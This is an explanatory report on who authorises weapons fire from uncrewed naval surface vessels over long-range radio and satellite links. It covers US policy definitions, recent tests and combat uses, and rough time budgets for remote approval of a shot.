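# Weapons release authority over long-range links to uncrewed ships

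## What does it mean to authorise a shot from an uncrewed ship?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, steered by a distant person or by its own software. Navies want USVs for scouting, hunting mines and submarines and, in some cases, carrying weapons. Weapons release authority is the power of an identified person to order a weapon fired at a target. On a crewed warship, that person can stand a few steps from the radar screens and launch controls. With a USV, the person is on another ship or ashore, so information about the target and the person's orders must cross a radio or satellite link. If the link fails when a decision to fire is needed, the USV either holds its fire or fires without that person's confirmation. Navies classify much about their links and fire-control systems, so public knowledge rests largely on policy documents, official statements and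 demonstrations.

The American vessels descend from Sea Hunter, a 132-foot trimaran meant to trail submarines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, christened it in 2016. It had no weapons, and in AFCEA's *DARPA Christens New Sea Robot Vessel Sea Hunter* its programme manager, Scott Littlefield, called its control arrangement "sparse supervisory control", with a human in charge but not "joysticking the vessel around". The Office of Naval Research later took over the ship. In 2026 a Navy witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, after years of tests with Sea Hunter and the Overlord prototypes, the Navy would stop funding prototypes and buy medium-sized USVs from a competitive market.

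### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to attack a target, together with the shots that carry it out. The table lists the steps in a generic engagement by a ship that needs a person's approval every time. Real systems may merge or repeat these steps.

| Step | Aboard the ship | Ashore or on another ship | Across the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar, cameras or radio receivers pick up a contact | Often nothing yet | A short alert |
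| Tracking | Software turns successive readings into position, course and speed | Staff compare the track with other sources | Track updates go out; sensor instructions come back |
| Identification | Software proposes what the contact is | A person judges whether it is hostile and whether the rules permit an attack | Images or other evidence go out; requests for another look come back |
| Approval | The ship keeps tracking and waits | The holder of weapons release authority decides | An order to fire at a named target, or a refusal |
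| Launch | The ship checks the order, updates its aim and fires | An operator watches and may call the attack off | Status reports go out; an abort order may come back |
| Assessment | Sensors look for the result | A person decides whether to fire again | Images and reports go out; a new order may come back |

Much of the early work can happen aboard. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, George Galdorisi of the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific describes a 2025 demonstration run by the US Joint Staff. Three USVs, each with cameras, infrared sensors and marine radar, used onboard software to detect, classify and track mock threat vessels. When one boat's software confirmed a contact, a message went out over a mesh network, in which boats relay each other's traffic, and the group closed on the target in formation. Galdorisi calls this a breakthrough and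 wants more trials like it. He reports no weapons fire. His account is decent evidence that a boat can send a finished track instead of raw video, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the track would be right.

A track is a handful of numbers and a label. A person ashore who receives only the label "missile boat" can approve the software's classification but cannot check it. Checking it takes pictures, which need far more bandwidth (the number of bits a link carries each second). Galdorisi proposes that, when bandwidth is scarce, AI should transmit "only what is vital for the decision-maker". That may well be necessary, but it also means that software filters the evidence before any person sees it.

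The approval is a very small message, and it goes out of date. The target moves between the last image and the launch, and a ferry may cross behind it. A careful commander therefore names the target and sets a time limit in the order, and the ship needs some way to check that the order came from its own side. Some weapons accept an abort command in flight if a link still reaches them. If the first shot misses, whether a second needs a new decision depends on how the commander worded the order.

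### Steering the ship is not firing its weapons

Steering an uncrewed ship, selecting a target, holding the authority to fire, and sending the firing command are four separate functions, though people who discuss these ships often treat them as one. Different people, or a mixture of people and machines, can perform them.

Sea Hunter's autonomy applied to steering. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA’s Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vessel Undergoes Testing* (2016), the ship completed a multi-waypoint mission in early testing with nobody directing its course or speed, and a remote station afloat or ashore could send it new tasks. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) also mentions remote piloting for missions or circumstances that required it. Breaking Defense reported that Littlefield contrasted the ship with the Predator drone, which a person operates constantly by remote control. Sea Hunter's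 supervisor would instead name an area to search for submarines and leave the ship to search it. Such a ship could cross an ocean by itself and still need an order to fire, while a boat under a pilot's constant control could carry a gun that selects its own targets. A link that is adequate for sending a new search area, which fits in a few lines of text, may also be useless for judging a target, which may require more.

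The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between controlling a ship and authorising it to fire. Galdorisi writes in an AFCEA article that the controllers of most Navy uncrewed craft must be "in the loop" all the time, meaning that they are driving the craft. The Congressional Research Service (2026) writes that navies can operate uncrewed vehicles remotely, semi-autonomously or autonomously, which also describes control of the vehicle and doesn't specify who chooses what to shoot.

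The main American policy document on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Selection can come seconds or hours before the shot. Software may find candidate targets and present them to an operator, with the operator still making the selection.

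The same directive refers to persons who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons, so the person with authority to fire may not be the one who sends the firing command. An admiral may hold the authority while a watch officer passes on the order and a technician sends the command. On a crewed ship these people can talk to each other across a room. With a USV, the separation between authority and command can cause failures. An intruder who has stolen valid codes can send a firing command without authority, and a jammed link can prevent a commander from exercising theirs.

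### In the loop, on the loop and the American definitions

A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop can stop an engagement that the machine would otherwise carry out. On a good link the two can look much alike, since in both cases somebody watches a screen and can prevent a shot. If contact is lost, the ship does not fire under the first arrangement, but under the second it does unless its designers have added a rule for lost contact.

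American policy does not use terms such as "in the loop", and the Department of Defense directive instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. This classification helps determine which weapons need approval from senior officials.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, determine when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

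Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system still counts as autonomous because it selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, but only roughly. Suppose an operator selects a particular enemy flotilla in the morning, the link drops, and the ship determines when to fire that afternoon. Under the directive, this can still count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though nobody was watching when the missile launched or could have called it back.

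How much room this leaves depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's text includes a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but excludes a general class or a specific type of target, so "that group of four ships" is a permissible selection for a semi-autonomous weapon, but "any missile boat" is not. Just Security reads the directive's examples only as a hint that broad classes are excluded, and says that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. A case that Just Security sets on land does remain open: a commander approves an attack on a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Ships also scatter, and they mix with merchant traffic. A USV that has lost its link for an hour must then work out which of the vessels around it its operator meant, and at some point that becomes target selection by the machine.

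The operator-supervised category has a different weakness over a long link. Its definition concerns how the weapon is built, but an operator's ability to end an engagement also depends on whether the stop order arrives. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the revision replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". He also notes that it dropped a requirement for people to be located with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to do this, so remote supervision can be no more reliable than the link.

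A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its owners allow. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes from this that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly in service as a semi-autonomous one. The same could be true of a missile launcher on a USV. A change to its software settings or standing orders could move it from one category to the other with no visible change to the ship.

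American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser demand than human approval of every shot. Many people nevertheless believe that it requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he is "simply wrong". That argument concerned the 2012 text, but the 2023 text keeps the same central phrase.

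Officials nonetheless describe their practice in loop terms. A Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a Pentagon official who says that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". It also describes a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not release. Under that doctrine, current systems count as "human in the loop" because "a human initiates actions", while in later systems AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor. This test differs slightly from the ordinary definition, under which a person who approves a target proposed by software is in the loop even though the software made the first move. The terms may shift again, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90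 days. The 2023 wording remains the latest public version.

### Two meanings of "delegated"

Delegated engagement authority is permission, given in advance, to fire without asking again. The phrase can refer to permission given to a subordinate human commander or to a machine, and the difference matters a lot for uncrewed ships. The directive's glossary does not define delegation.

Suppose a fleet commander ashore holds the authority to fire a USV's missiles and expects to lose her satellite link. She may pass the authority to the captain of a destroyer 25 km from the USV. He then looks at each target and decides whether to fire, so a human is still in the loop. He has a lower rank than the commander and may know less about the wider battle but more about the situation around him, and his link to the USV is much shorter.

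Or she may load conditions into the USV itself, such as an instruction to attack any vessel that transmits with a certain type of radar inside a set area of sea until midnight. The attraction is that the USV needs no link at the moment of firing, but no person looks at the particular target either. Because the conditions describe a class of ships and not a specific group, this would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Strictly, only a person can hold weapons release authority, so the commander has used hers early, on targets she has not seen.

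In an intermediate arrangement, she selects a particular frigate as the target and leaves only the timing to the uncrewed ship. A navy could truthfully describe all three arrangements as "delegated", so a claim that it has delegated authority to fire means very little unless the navy also specifies who or what received that authority and which choices it covers.

### Three kinds of link

A line-of-sight radio link runs directly between two antennas, so the curve of the Earth limits its range at sea. A standard approximation puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. Two ships with antennas 16 m above the water can therefore communicate across about 33 km. If one of those antennas is instead on an aircraft at 3,600 m, the range increases to about 260 km, so a relay aircraft can be very useful to a low-lying boat. These are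 geometric limits, and the range can be much shorter if the transmitter is weak or a jammer (a device that transmits radio energy to stop a receiver from recovering the wanted signal) is operating.

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at about 35,800 km, so a single satellite can serve a large part of an ocean. A signal going up and down again travels at least 71,600 km, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. This delay between sending a message and its arrival is called latency. Round-trip latency, which includes the reply, is at least twice as long, or about half a second. That delay makes it awkward to steer a fast boat by remote control, but by itself it seldom matters much for approving a missile shot.

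Low-orbit satellites, such as those in SpaceX's Starlink network, fly several hundred kilometres up. A signal's trip through space can take only a few thousandths of a second, although routing on the ground adds delay. Each satellite passes overhead within minutes, so the service needs many of them, and the ship's terminal must keep switching from one to the next.

Any of these links can be lost, so that it carries no usable messages, or degraded, so that it carries them too slowly, too rarely or too unreliably for the task. The same link may therefore be good enough for a sailing order but too poor for identifying a target. One engagement may also depend on several links in a row. AFCEA reported that Sea Hunter's designers planned for the ship to receive another vessel's radio call and relay it by satellite to a distant operator. A break in either link would have ended the conversation.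 In the invented case above, the destroyer captain at 25 km can approve a shot over line-of-sight radio alone, while the fleet commander ashore needs the satellite as well.

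## Who has made the firing decision in tests and in combat?

Remote human operators made the firing decision in the two American demonstrations for which the Navy has said who made it. Uncrewed boats have since sunk warships and struck a naval base, but governments have published much less about who made the decisions in those attacks. Many of these boats are one-way weapons that explode against the target. They fire nothing, so the closest equivalent to a firing decision is the decision to send the boat at a particular target and let the run continue.

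### American tests

Engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, in Virginia, designed an armed boat on the assumption that its link would be poor. The division's *‘Realm of the Possible’ Revealed by Multi-Mission Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2018) sets out a plan to put Hellfire missiles and a gun on a boat built by Textron, with a gunfire demonstration that year and a live missile shoot in 2019. Kevin Green, a technical lead on the project, wanted to automate the whole attack sequence "with minimal dependence on what is usually an unreliable datalink". He argued that the weapons had to be as automated as the boat, both to save operators and to work reliably beyond line of sight.

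NSWC Dahlgren Division's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019) describes a demonstration on 18 July 2019 at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. The Expeditionary Warfare USV, a 40-foot boat with a Longbow Hellfire launcher and a .50 calibre machine gun, searched by itself for potential threats off a beach and in a bay, while Dahlgren staff decided whether to engage them. Its weapons could identify targets automatically from video and infrared images, alert the operator and calculate the aim. Bob Gripshover, the programme manager, said his team was not developing weapons "where the machine is in control". Operators could run the system from shore or from a ship, but the division didn't say where they sat that day. It also reported no live shot, so the demonstration is evidence of how the designers divided the work between software and people, but offers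 little evidence of whether an order to fire gets through.

In September 2021 the USV Ranger, one of the Overlord prototypes, fired an SM-6, a large missile that the Navy can use against aircraft, missiles and ships. TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026) mentions a containerised launcher with four cells, but not the target, the operator or the link. An SM-6 can fly well past the horizon of a small ship's radar, so a realistic long-range shot would need target data from another ship or an aircraft. Whoever approved the shot would need one link to receive that data and another to send the order to the launcher.

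The fullest public account of a live firing is from the exercise Digital Talon in the Gulf. On 23 October 2023, Task Force 59, which brings uncrewed craft and AI into the US 5th Fleet's operations in the Middle East, launched several loitering munitions from a Martac T38 Devil Ray boat. These small flying weapons carry a camera and can circle before they dive. Binnie, in *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions*, reports that a human operator ashore, at the task force's Robotics Operations Centre, made the engagement decisions and that all the firings hit a simulated enemy target. The fleet's video shows the camera feed guiding a munition to a stationary floating target.

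With a weapon like this, the operator can look at the target again after launch, as long as the pictures keep arriving. That makes this firing a better model of remote control than the firing of a missile that nobody can watch or redirect. But the account doesn't mention the type of link, the distance it covered, or jamming. The phrase "made the engagement decisions" suggests that the operator held weapons release authority, but the operator may have been carrying out a senior officer's instruction.

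Two more American firings took place near Hawaii during Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) 2026, a large multinational exercise. On 17 July a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat, engaged the hulk of the assault ship Peleliu. According to EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), apparently a repost of the Navy's release, operators on Kauai took control after the boat's launch at sea, handled its transit, identified the target and carried out the engagement. The release names the sailor "at the helm", Logan Moore, but not the weapon or the person who approved the attack.

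It also states that these operators control USVs "from beyond line of sight". This describes their usual work and doesn't establish that a satellite carried the orders on 17 July. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) adds that operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar. In either case, identifying a huge hulk that they expect to find on an instrumented range is an easy test of a remote operator's judgement.

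In the other RIMPAC firing, a Saildrone Surveyor, a sail-powered USV, launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGMs), successors to the Hellfire with a range of about 18 km. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026) reports that the launch used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System and was coordinated with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group. Lockheed Martin, which makes the missile, calls the engagement system remotely operated, but that does not establish whether the operator was on a nearby ship within ordinary radio range or across an ocean.

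Accounts of the target data differ. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin, Saildrone Demonstrate USV Missile Launch* (2026) reports that the boat acted on data "for a surrogate high-speed surface craft", while The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Completes Missile Launch Test Aboard its Sail-Powered Surveyor* (2026) reports that the data came from another craft. These accounts could both be true. If another craft did supply the track, the test shows that a USV can serve as a remote launcher, but not that a person can judge a target through the USV's own sensors. TechRadar writes that the decision to use the weapons stayed strictly human, but does not attribute this to the Navy or the companies. The claim is plausible for a remotely operated system, but it is weaker evidence than the fleet's explicit statement about Digital Talon.

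### The strike on Bandar Abbas

American forces first used sea drones in combat on 12 July 2026, when three Saronic Corsairs hit Bandar Abbas, an Iranian naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. The Corsair is a 24-foot boat that can carry about 1,000 pounds of explosives. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) that the target was a submarine and ship maintenance facility. It did not say who operated the boats, what link they used or who approved the attack.

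A US defence official said that CENTCOM conducted the operation directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy, according to a USNI News report relayed by The Aviationist (2026). This narrows down the chain of command but doesn't identify who approved the attack. The boat's design doesn't establish how much that person controlled either, because a Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision (gCaptain, *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz*, 2026).

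CENTCOM's video, which is more informative than its statement, combines overhead footage with a view from a camera on one Corsair during its final approach to the pier. That Corsair then blew up, so it had almost certainly sent the pictures by radio beforehand, perhaps through the aircraft overhead. At least one link out of the harbour was therefore working late in the attack. The video can't show whether an order to turn away would have reached the Corsair.

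A continuous link was less necessary because the target could not move away. The onboard view shows a Ghadir-class midget submarine out of the water on a maintenance gantry, and Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) describes the boats approaching the dock from different angles. Commanders could have chosen the aim points before launch and left the boats to finish the run alone. Under the American definitions, this could still count as a semi-autonomous attack. An attack on a moving ship among merchant vessels would have depended much more on the link.

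Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the strike. He told Military Times (*CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems*, 2026) that there was not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of USVs for strikes. There is hardly any evidence on remote approval specifically.

### Ukraine's boats, and Iran's

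Ukraine has far more combat experience and has two main families of boat, the Magura and the Sea Baby. Ryan's *The Corsair Strikes* traces how Ukraine built its fleet of sea drones from small boats, explosives, outboard motors and remote control kits. Magura V5 boats sank the Russian corvette Ivanovets on the night of 31 January 2024. Ukraine sank the landing ship Caesar Kunikov a fortnight later and the patrol ship Sergey Kotov in early March.

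The Sergey Kotov was guarding the approaches to the Kerch bridge when it sank. A warship on patrol can change course, so an attacker needs either fresh information during the run or software that can follow the target. The remote control kits suggest that people steered at least some of these attacks, which makes the attacks better evidence for remote control in combat than the strike on a docked submarine. Ryan doesn't say, for any of the sinkings, who identified the ship, who approved the attack or when the last picture reached them.

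Ryan cites a Ukrainian claim that, by July 2026, its uncrewed maritime forces had hit or destroyed 116 vessels in two weeks, or about eight a day, in a campaign against Russia's "shadow fleet". Even if the true number is much lower, people or machines were making many targeting decisions, and outsiders can't tell from a total how carefully they made them.

Ukraine has also fired missiles from its boats. TechRadar reports that Magura boats have shot down Russian helicopters with adapted R-73 air-to-air missiles, and mentions a claim that they also downed an Su-30 fighter. The Aviationist describes the weapons as adapted infrared-guided missiles, which home in on an aircraft's heat. The seeker typically has to find that heat before launch, while the aircraft is close and in view. A helicopter at 200 km/h covers about 55 metres every second, so the operator may have well under a minute to recognise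 it and fire. Neither outlet explains whether a person triggered each launch or the boat could fire by itself once its seeker had found a target. This omission matters because a slow link would hurt most in these firings.

In the most recent and most distant Ukrainian case, two USVs sank the Russian warship Merkuriy at its dock in Benghazi, Libya, on 22 November 2026, and Ukraine confirmed that it had deployed seven in the operation, according to Shephard Media's *November drone digest* (2026). Benghazi is well over 1,000 km from Ukraine, too far for line-of-sight radio to reach the boats from there. A satellite or a closer relay may have carried the orders, or an operator may have been nearby. As at Bandar Abbas, the target was tied up at a known location, so the boats could have made the last part of the run without any link.

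Other forces use armed or explosive USVs too. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran supports, have sent explosive boats against naval vessels in the Red Sea. In a more unusual case, Iran's own Revolutionary Guards launched an uncrewed boat in the Strait of Hormuz on 28 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines* gives CENTCOM's account that an American aircraft destroyed the boat before it laid any mines. That account comes only from Iran's enemy. If it is right, the decision that mattered was where to lay the mines, because a mine can explode days later without an order from anyone.

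### What the Navy has told Congress about large USVs

The American ships still in planning would carry heavier weapons than any of these boats. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes large USVs as "adjunct" magazines, extra stores of missiles for the crewed ships they work with. In 2025 the Navy merged its large and medium USV programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. According to a press report quoted in the paper, the weapon is expected to be the Mk 70, a container with four launch cells for missiles such as the SM-6 and the Tomahawk.

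The main text of this January 2026 edition contains no Navy statement about who will approve a shot. It lists the Navy's concept of operations, meaning how it intends to use the ships, as an open issue for Congress, along with the risk of miscalculation or escalation at sea. In its 2026 budget submission, the Navy says it expects the craft to cross oceans, stay out for weeks and operate either with carrier and surface groups or independently. The term "adjunct magazine" describes only the craft in a group, which are the easier case because a crewed ship would be within radio range. Craft operating independently would depend on long-range links.

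O'Rourke (2022), in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*, wrote that large USVs with 16 to 32 missile tubes might sometimes carry a few crew members, particularly in the nearer term. The defence act for fiscal 2026 rules this out for the first batch of the new craft by requiring the Secretary of the Navy to certify, before the Navy can contract to build them, that they will operate without human support systems. The act also requires contracts for medium and large USVs to include a 720-hour demonstration of propulsion and electrical systems without maintenance or repair. The provisions that the Congressional Research Service reproduces contain no rule on who may fire.

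The Navy has come closest to a public answer in its Fighting Instructions of February 2026, which assign medium USVs to "scouting, screening, and striking". Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said that "Delegated Autonomy Levels" would define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently". Military Times reports that the level depends partly on whether the unit can sense what is around it, work out what matters and "deliver effects" without waiting for higher headquarters. In military usage, "effects" can mean missile strikes, but also jamming or deception.

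Caudle uses the same scale for the freedom given to a captain and to a computer, so his quoted words leave unclear whether a higher level for an armed USV would give more freedom to its software or to a remote officer. Congress may know more than the public, because GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, delivered information from its review of the Navy's autonomous vessel technology in a classified report.

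The Theodore Roosevelt carrier group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September 2026 with a large USV. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said of the USV, "Imagine having more guns out there." The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) cites a person familiar with the ship who identified it as the Seahawk, a 145-ton prototype that the Navy has used for experiments alongside Sea Hunter. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) notes that the Navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what payload it carries, so Cao's remark is better evidence that the Navy wants guns on USVs than that this one has any.

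### Firing over a satellite link under jamming

The hard case is a shot that a person approves over a long satellite link while an enemy tries to jam the link. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the accounts cited above do not settle the point, although others may.

| Date | Vessel and weapon | Target | Operator's position | Link | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2019 | Expeditionary Warfare USV; Hellfire launcher and .50 calibre gun | Exercise targets; no live shot reported | Shore or ship | Unconfirmed | Dahlgren operators |
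| September 2021 | Ranger; SM-6 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 23 October 2023 | Devil Ray; loitering munitions | Stationary floating target | Operations centre ashore | Unconfirmed | Operator ashore |
| January to March 2024 | Ukrainian attack boats; explosives | Three Russian warships | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Dates unconfirmed | Magura; adapted air-to-air missiles | Russian helicopters, possibly a fighter | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
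| 12 July 2026 | Three Corsairs; explosives | Submarine and ship maintenance facility | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; video got out | Unconfirmed |
| 17 July 2026 | GARC; weapon unnamed | Hulk of the Peleliu | Kauai | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| RIMPAC, June to July 2026 | Saildrone Surveyor; two JAGMs | Surrogate fast craft | Unconfirmed | Remote; type unconfirmed | A person, according to TechRadar |
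| 22 November 2026 | Two Ukrainian USVs | Merkuriy, in dock | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The available evidence confirms no case in which a person's order to fire reached an uncrewed ship over a long-range link despite jamming, though there may well have been some. The most likely cases are Ukrainian, since none of the accounts of the American tests mentions jamming. Ukraine's boats face heavy jamming and have relied on Starlink, which has at times failed them. But some Ukrainian weapons now guide themselves to a target when jamming cuts the link, so a hit under jamming doesn't prove that a person's order got through.

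An outsider could not count a firing as a hard case without knowing which link carried the approval, whether anyone was jamming it, and how old the operator's last picture was. Distance adds another difficulty for the US Navy. Caudle conceded in October 2026 that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, but told his audience to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific.

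## How much data and time does one remote authorisation take?

A person who approves a shot from far away judges a slightly old picture, and the ship then acts on a slightly old order. Adding up the delays gives a rough time budget for one approval:

total delay = sensing and processing + (message size ÷ data rate) + propagation + human judgement + referral + return of the order

Sensing and processing is the time the ship's radar, cameras and software need to produce something worth sending. Transfer time is the message size divided by the data rate, and propagation is the time the signal spends travelling. Referral is the time the operator spends asking somebody more senior, and is zero if that isn't needed. The order also takes time to transfer and propagate on the way back, but it is such a short message that the transfer time rarely matters.

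Transfer and propagation delays have different remedies, although people often call both "lag". A faster modem shortens only the transfer, and a lower satellite shortens only the propagation. A 200-kilobyte image (1.6 million bits) takes about 11 minutes to send at 2.4 kilobits a second and 1.6 seconds at 1 megabit a second. A geostationary hop adds 0.24 seconds to either figure, while a hop through a satellite at 550 km adds only about 4 milliseconds. For this image, transfer and propagation over a geostationary link take equal time at about 6.7 megabits a second. At lower rates, the size of the image matters more than the height of the satellite.

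The formula covers a single pass with nothing repeated. An operator who asks for another look repeats most of the steps, which adds another 11 minutes on the slowest link. Encryption, error correction and repeated packets also use up part of the advertised data rate. Navies don't generally publish how long their officers take to judge a target or refer it to a superior, so all the human decision times in the examples below are assumptions.

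### How fast each link carries a picture

The slowest links in common military use are narrowband satellite channels, which trade speed for small antennas and wide coverage. The American system is the Mobile User Objective System (MUOS), a set of geostationary satellites that work much like mobile phone masts. *The Mobile User Objective System* (Oetting and Jen, 2011) gives data rates from 2.4 to 384 kilobits a second and a round trip of 640 milliseconds between a user's terminal and the ground station, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 480 milliseconds. The paper predates the first launch, so these are design values.

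They also describe a requirement that every simulated user have a working link at least 97 per cent of the time, averaged over a year. That allows an average of up to 43 minutes a day without a link, when no time budget applies. But the network's managers can interrupt low-priority traffic when necessary, so a request to fire need not wait behind routine messages.

The bottom of that speed range is still relevant. GAO's *Satellite Communications* found in 2021 that the MUOS satellites had let the military keep using its older narrowband channels and the Pentagon had not taken full advantage of the newer service.

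Geostationary broadband is thousands of times faster than the slowest narrowband channel. L3Harris (2026) sells the US Navy a terminal for small warships and support ships that can send and receive at up to 21.4 megabits a second, over military or commercial satellites. That is the maker's maximum, and it is shared by everything aboard that uses the terminal. The U.S. Navy's *Satellite Communications (SPACE)*, a budget document for fiscal 2020, describes a broadcast service that delivers up to 45 megabits a second per satellite transponder, but only from shore to ship. A USV could receive intelligence quickly over this service but would need another link to send back pictures of the target.

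Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025), in *FjordLink*, independently tested low-orbit broadband from a research ship in the Kiel Fjord in Germany, taking over 500,000 measurements in four months with a Starlink dish and two 5G modems. While the ship was moving, Starlink's median round trip was 46 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of round trips took less than about 82 milliseconds. Travel to and from a satellite at 550 km accounts for only about 7 milliseconds of a round trip, so most of the delay came from the network. The mean upload rate was about 36 megabits a second, with a standard deviation of 14. Starlink's own figures for the ships that recover SpaceX rockets are similar, at up to 40 megabits a second and 50 milliseconds. The fjord is sheltered, close to ground stations and free of jamming, so performance would probably be worse on a warship in mid-Pacific.

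The fjord measurements also give a rough idea of how line-of-sight radio performs, although a civilian phone network is an imperfect stand-in for a naval radio. The two 5G services averaged 41 and 49 megabits a second while the ship was moving, and their median round trips were slightly shorter than Starlink's. Their slowest round trips were much longer than Starlink's, with the slowest 1 per cent taking at least 450 milliseconds on one service and 1,376 milliseconds on the other. Performance fell as the ship moved away from the coast.

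| Link | Data rate from ship | 200-kilobyte image | Shortest one-way propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband satellite, slowest | 2.4 kilobits/s | 667 s (11 minutes) | 0.24 s |
| Narrowband satellite, fastest | 384 kilobits/s | 4.2 s | 0.24 s |
| Illustrative broadband share | 1 megabit/s | 1.6 s | Depends on satellite |
| Geostationary broadband, maximum | 21.4 megabits/s | 0.07 s | 0.24 s |
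| Low-orbit broadband, measured mean | 36 megabits/s | 0.04 s | 0.004 s |
| 5G near the coast, measured means | 41 to 49 megabits/s | 0.03 to 0.04 s | 0.0001 s at 33 km |

The table leaves out "assured secure" satellite services, which may be the kind a navy would most want for an order to fire. The National Academies' *Navy's Needs in Space for Providing Future Capabilities* (2005) lists them as one of four classes of military satellite communications, alongside wideband, narrowband and commercial.

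In the examples below, broadband means a 1-megabit-a-second share of a terminal's capacity, since one USV is unlikely to have all of it free for one picture. The evidence is a single 200-kilobyte image unless stated otherwise. The order is 200 bytes, enough for a target, a time limit and some authentication. The examples assume no errors, queues or jamming.

### A missile strike on a fixed target

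Suppose a USV can fire a missile at a building or a docked ship, as in the strike on Bandar Abbas. Assume the USV or another craft photographs the target and needs 10 seconds to process the image, the operator studies it for 5 minutes, and a senior officer and a lawyer take another 15 minutes.

| Step | Narrowband, 2.4 kilobits/s | Geostationary, 1 megabit/s | Low orbit, 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
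| Sensing and processing | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Image transfer | 667 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Propagation to operator | 0.24 s | 0.24 s | 0.004 s |
| Human judgement | 300 s | 300 s | 300 s |
| Referral | 900 s | 900 s | 900 s |
| Return of the order | 0.9 s | 0.24 s | 0.005 s |
| Total | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The two broadband totals are both about 20 minutes and differ by about half a second. The narrowband link lengthens the process by only about half, which matters little because the target is a building and will not move. A poor link is therefore a weak reason to take the person out of the decision for this kind of attack.

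After 31 minutes, the people near the target may have changed, and the operator's picture is too old to show, for example, whether a ferry has tied up at the same pier. A missile that averages 250 metres a second then needs nearly 7 minutes to cover 100 km, a delay that a commander on a crewed ship also faces. A newer picture just before launch would help in both cases, but sending it over the narrowband link would take another 11 minutes, which would undo part of the benefit.

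### A gun aimed from far away

If an operator aims at a boat in a picture that is one second old, and the gun responds one second later, the rounds go where the boat was two seconds earlier. A boat moving at 20 metres a second, or about 39 knots, travels 40 metres in that time. A two-second delay is pessimistic but plausible. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) cites one-way delays of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for remotely piloted aircraft flown beyond line of sight, which makes a round trip of 0.5 to 2 seconds.

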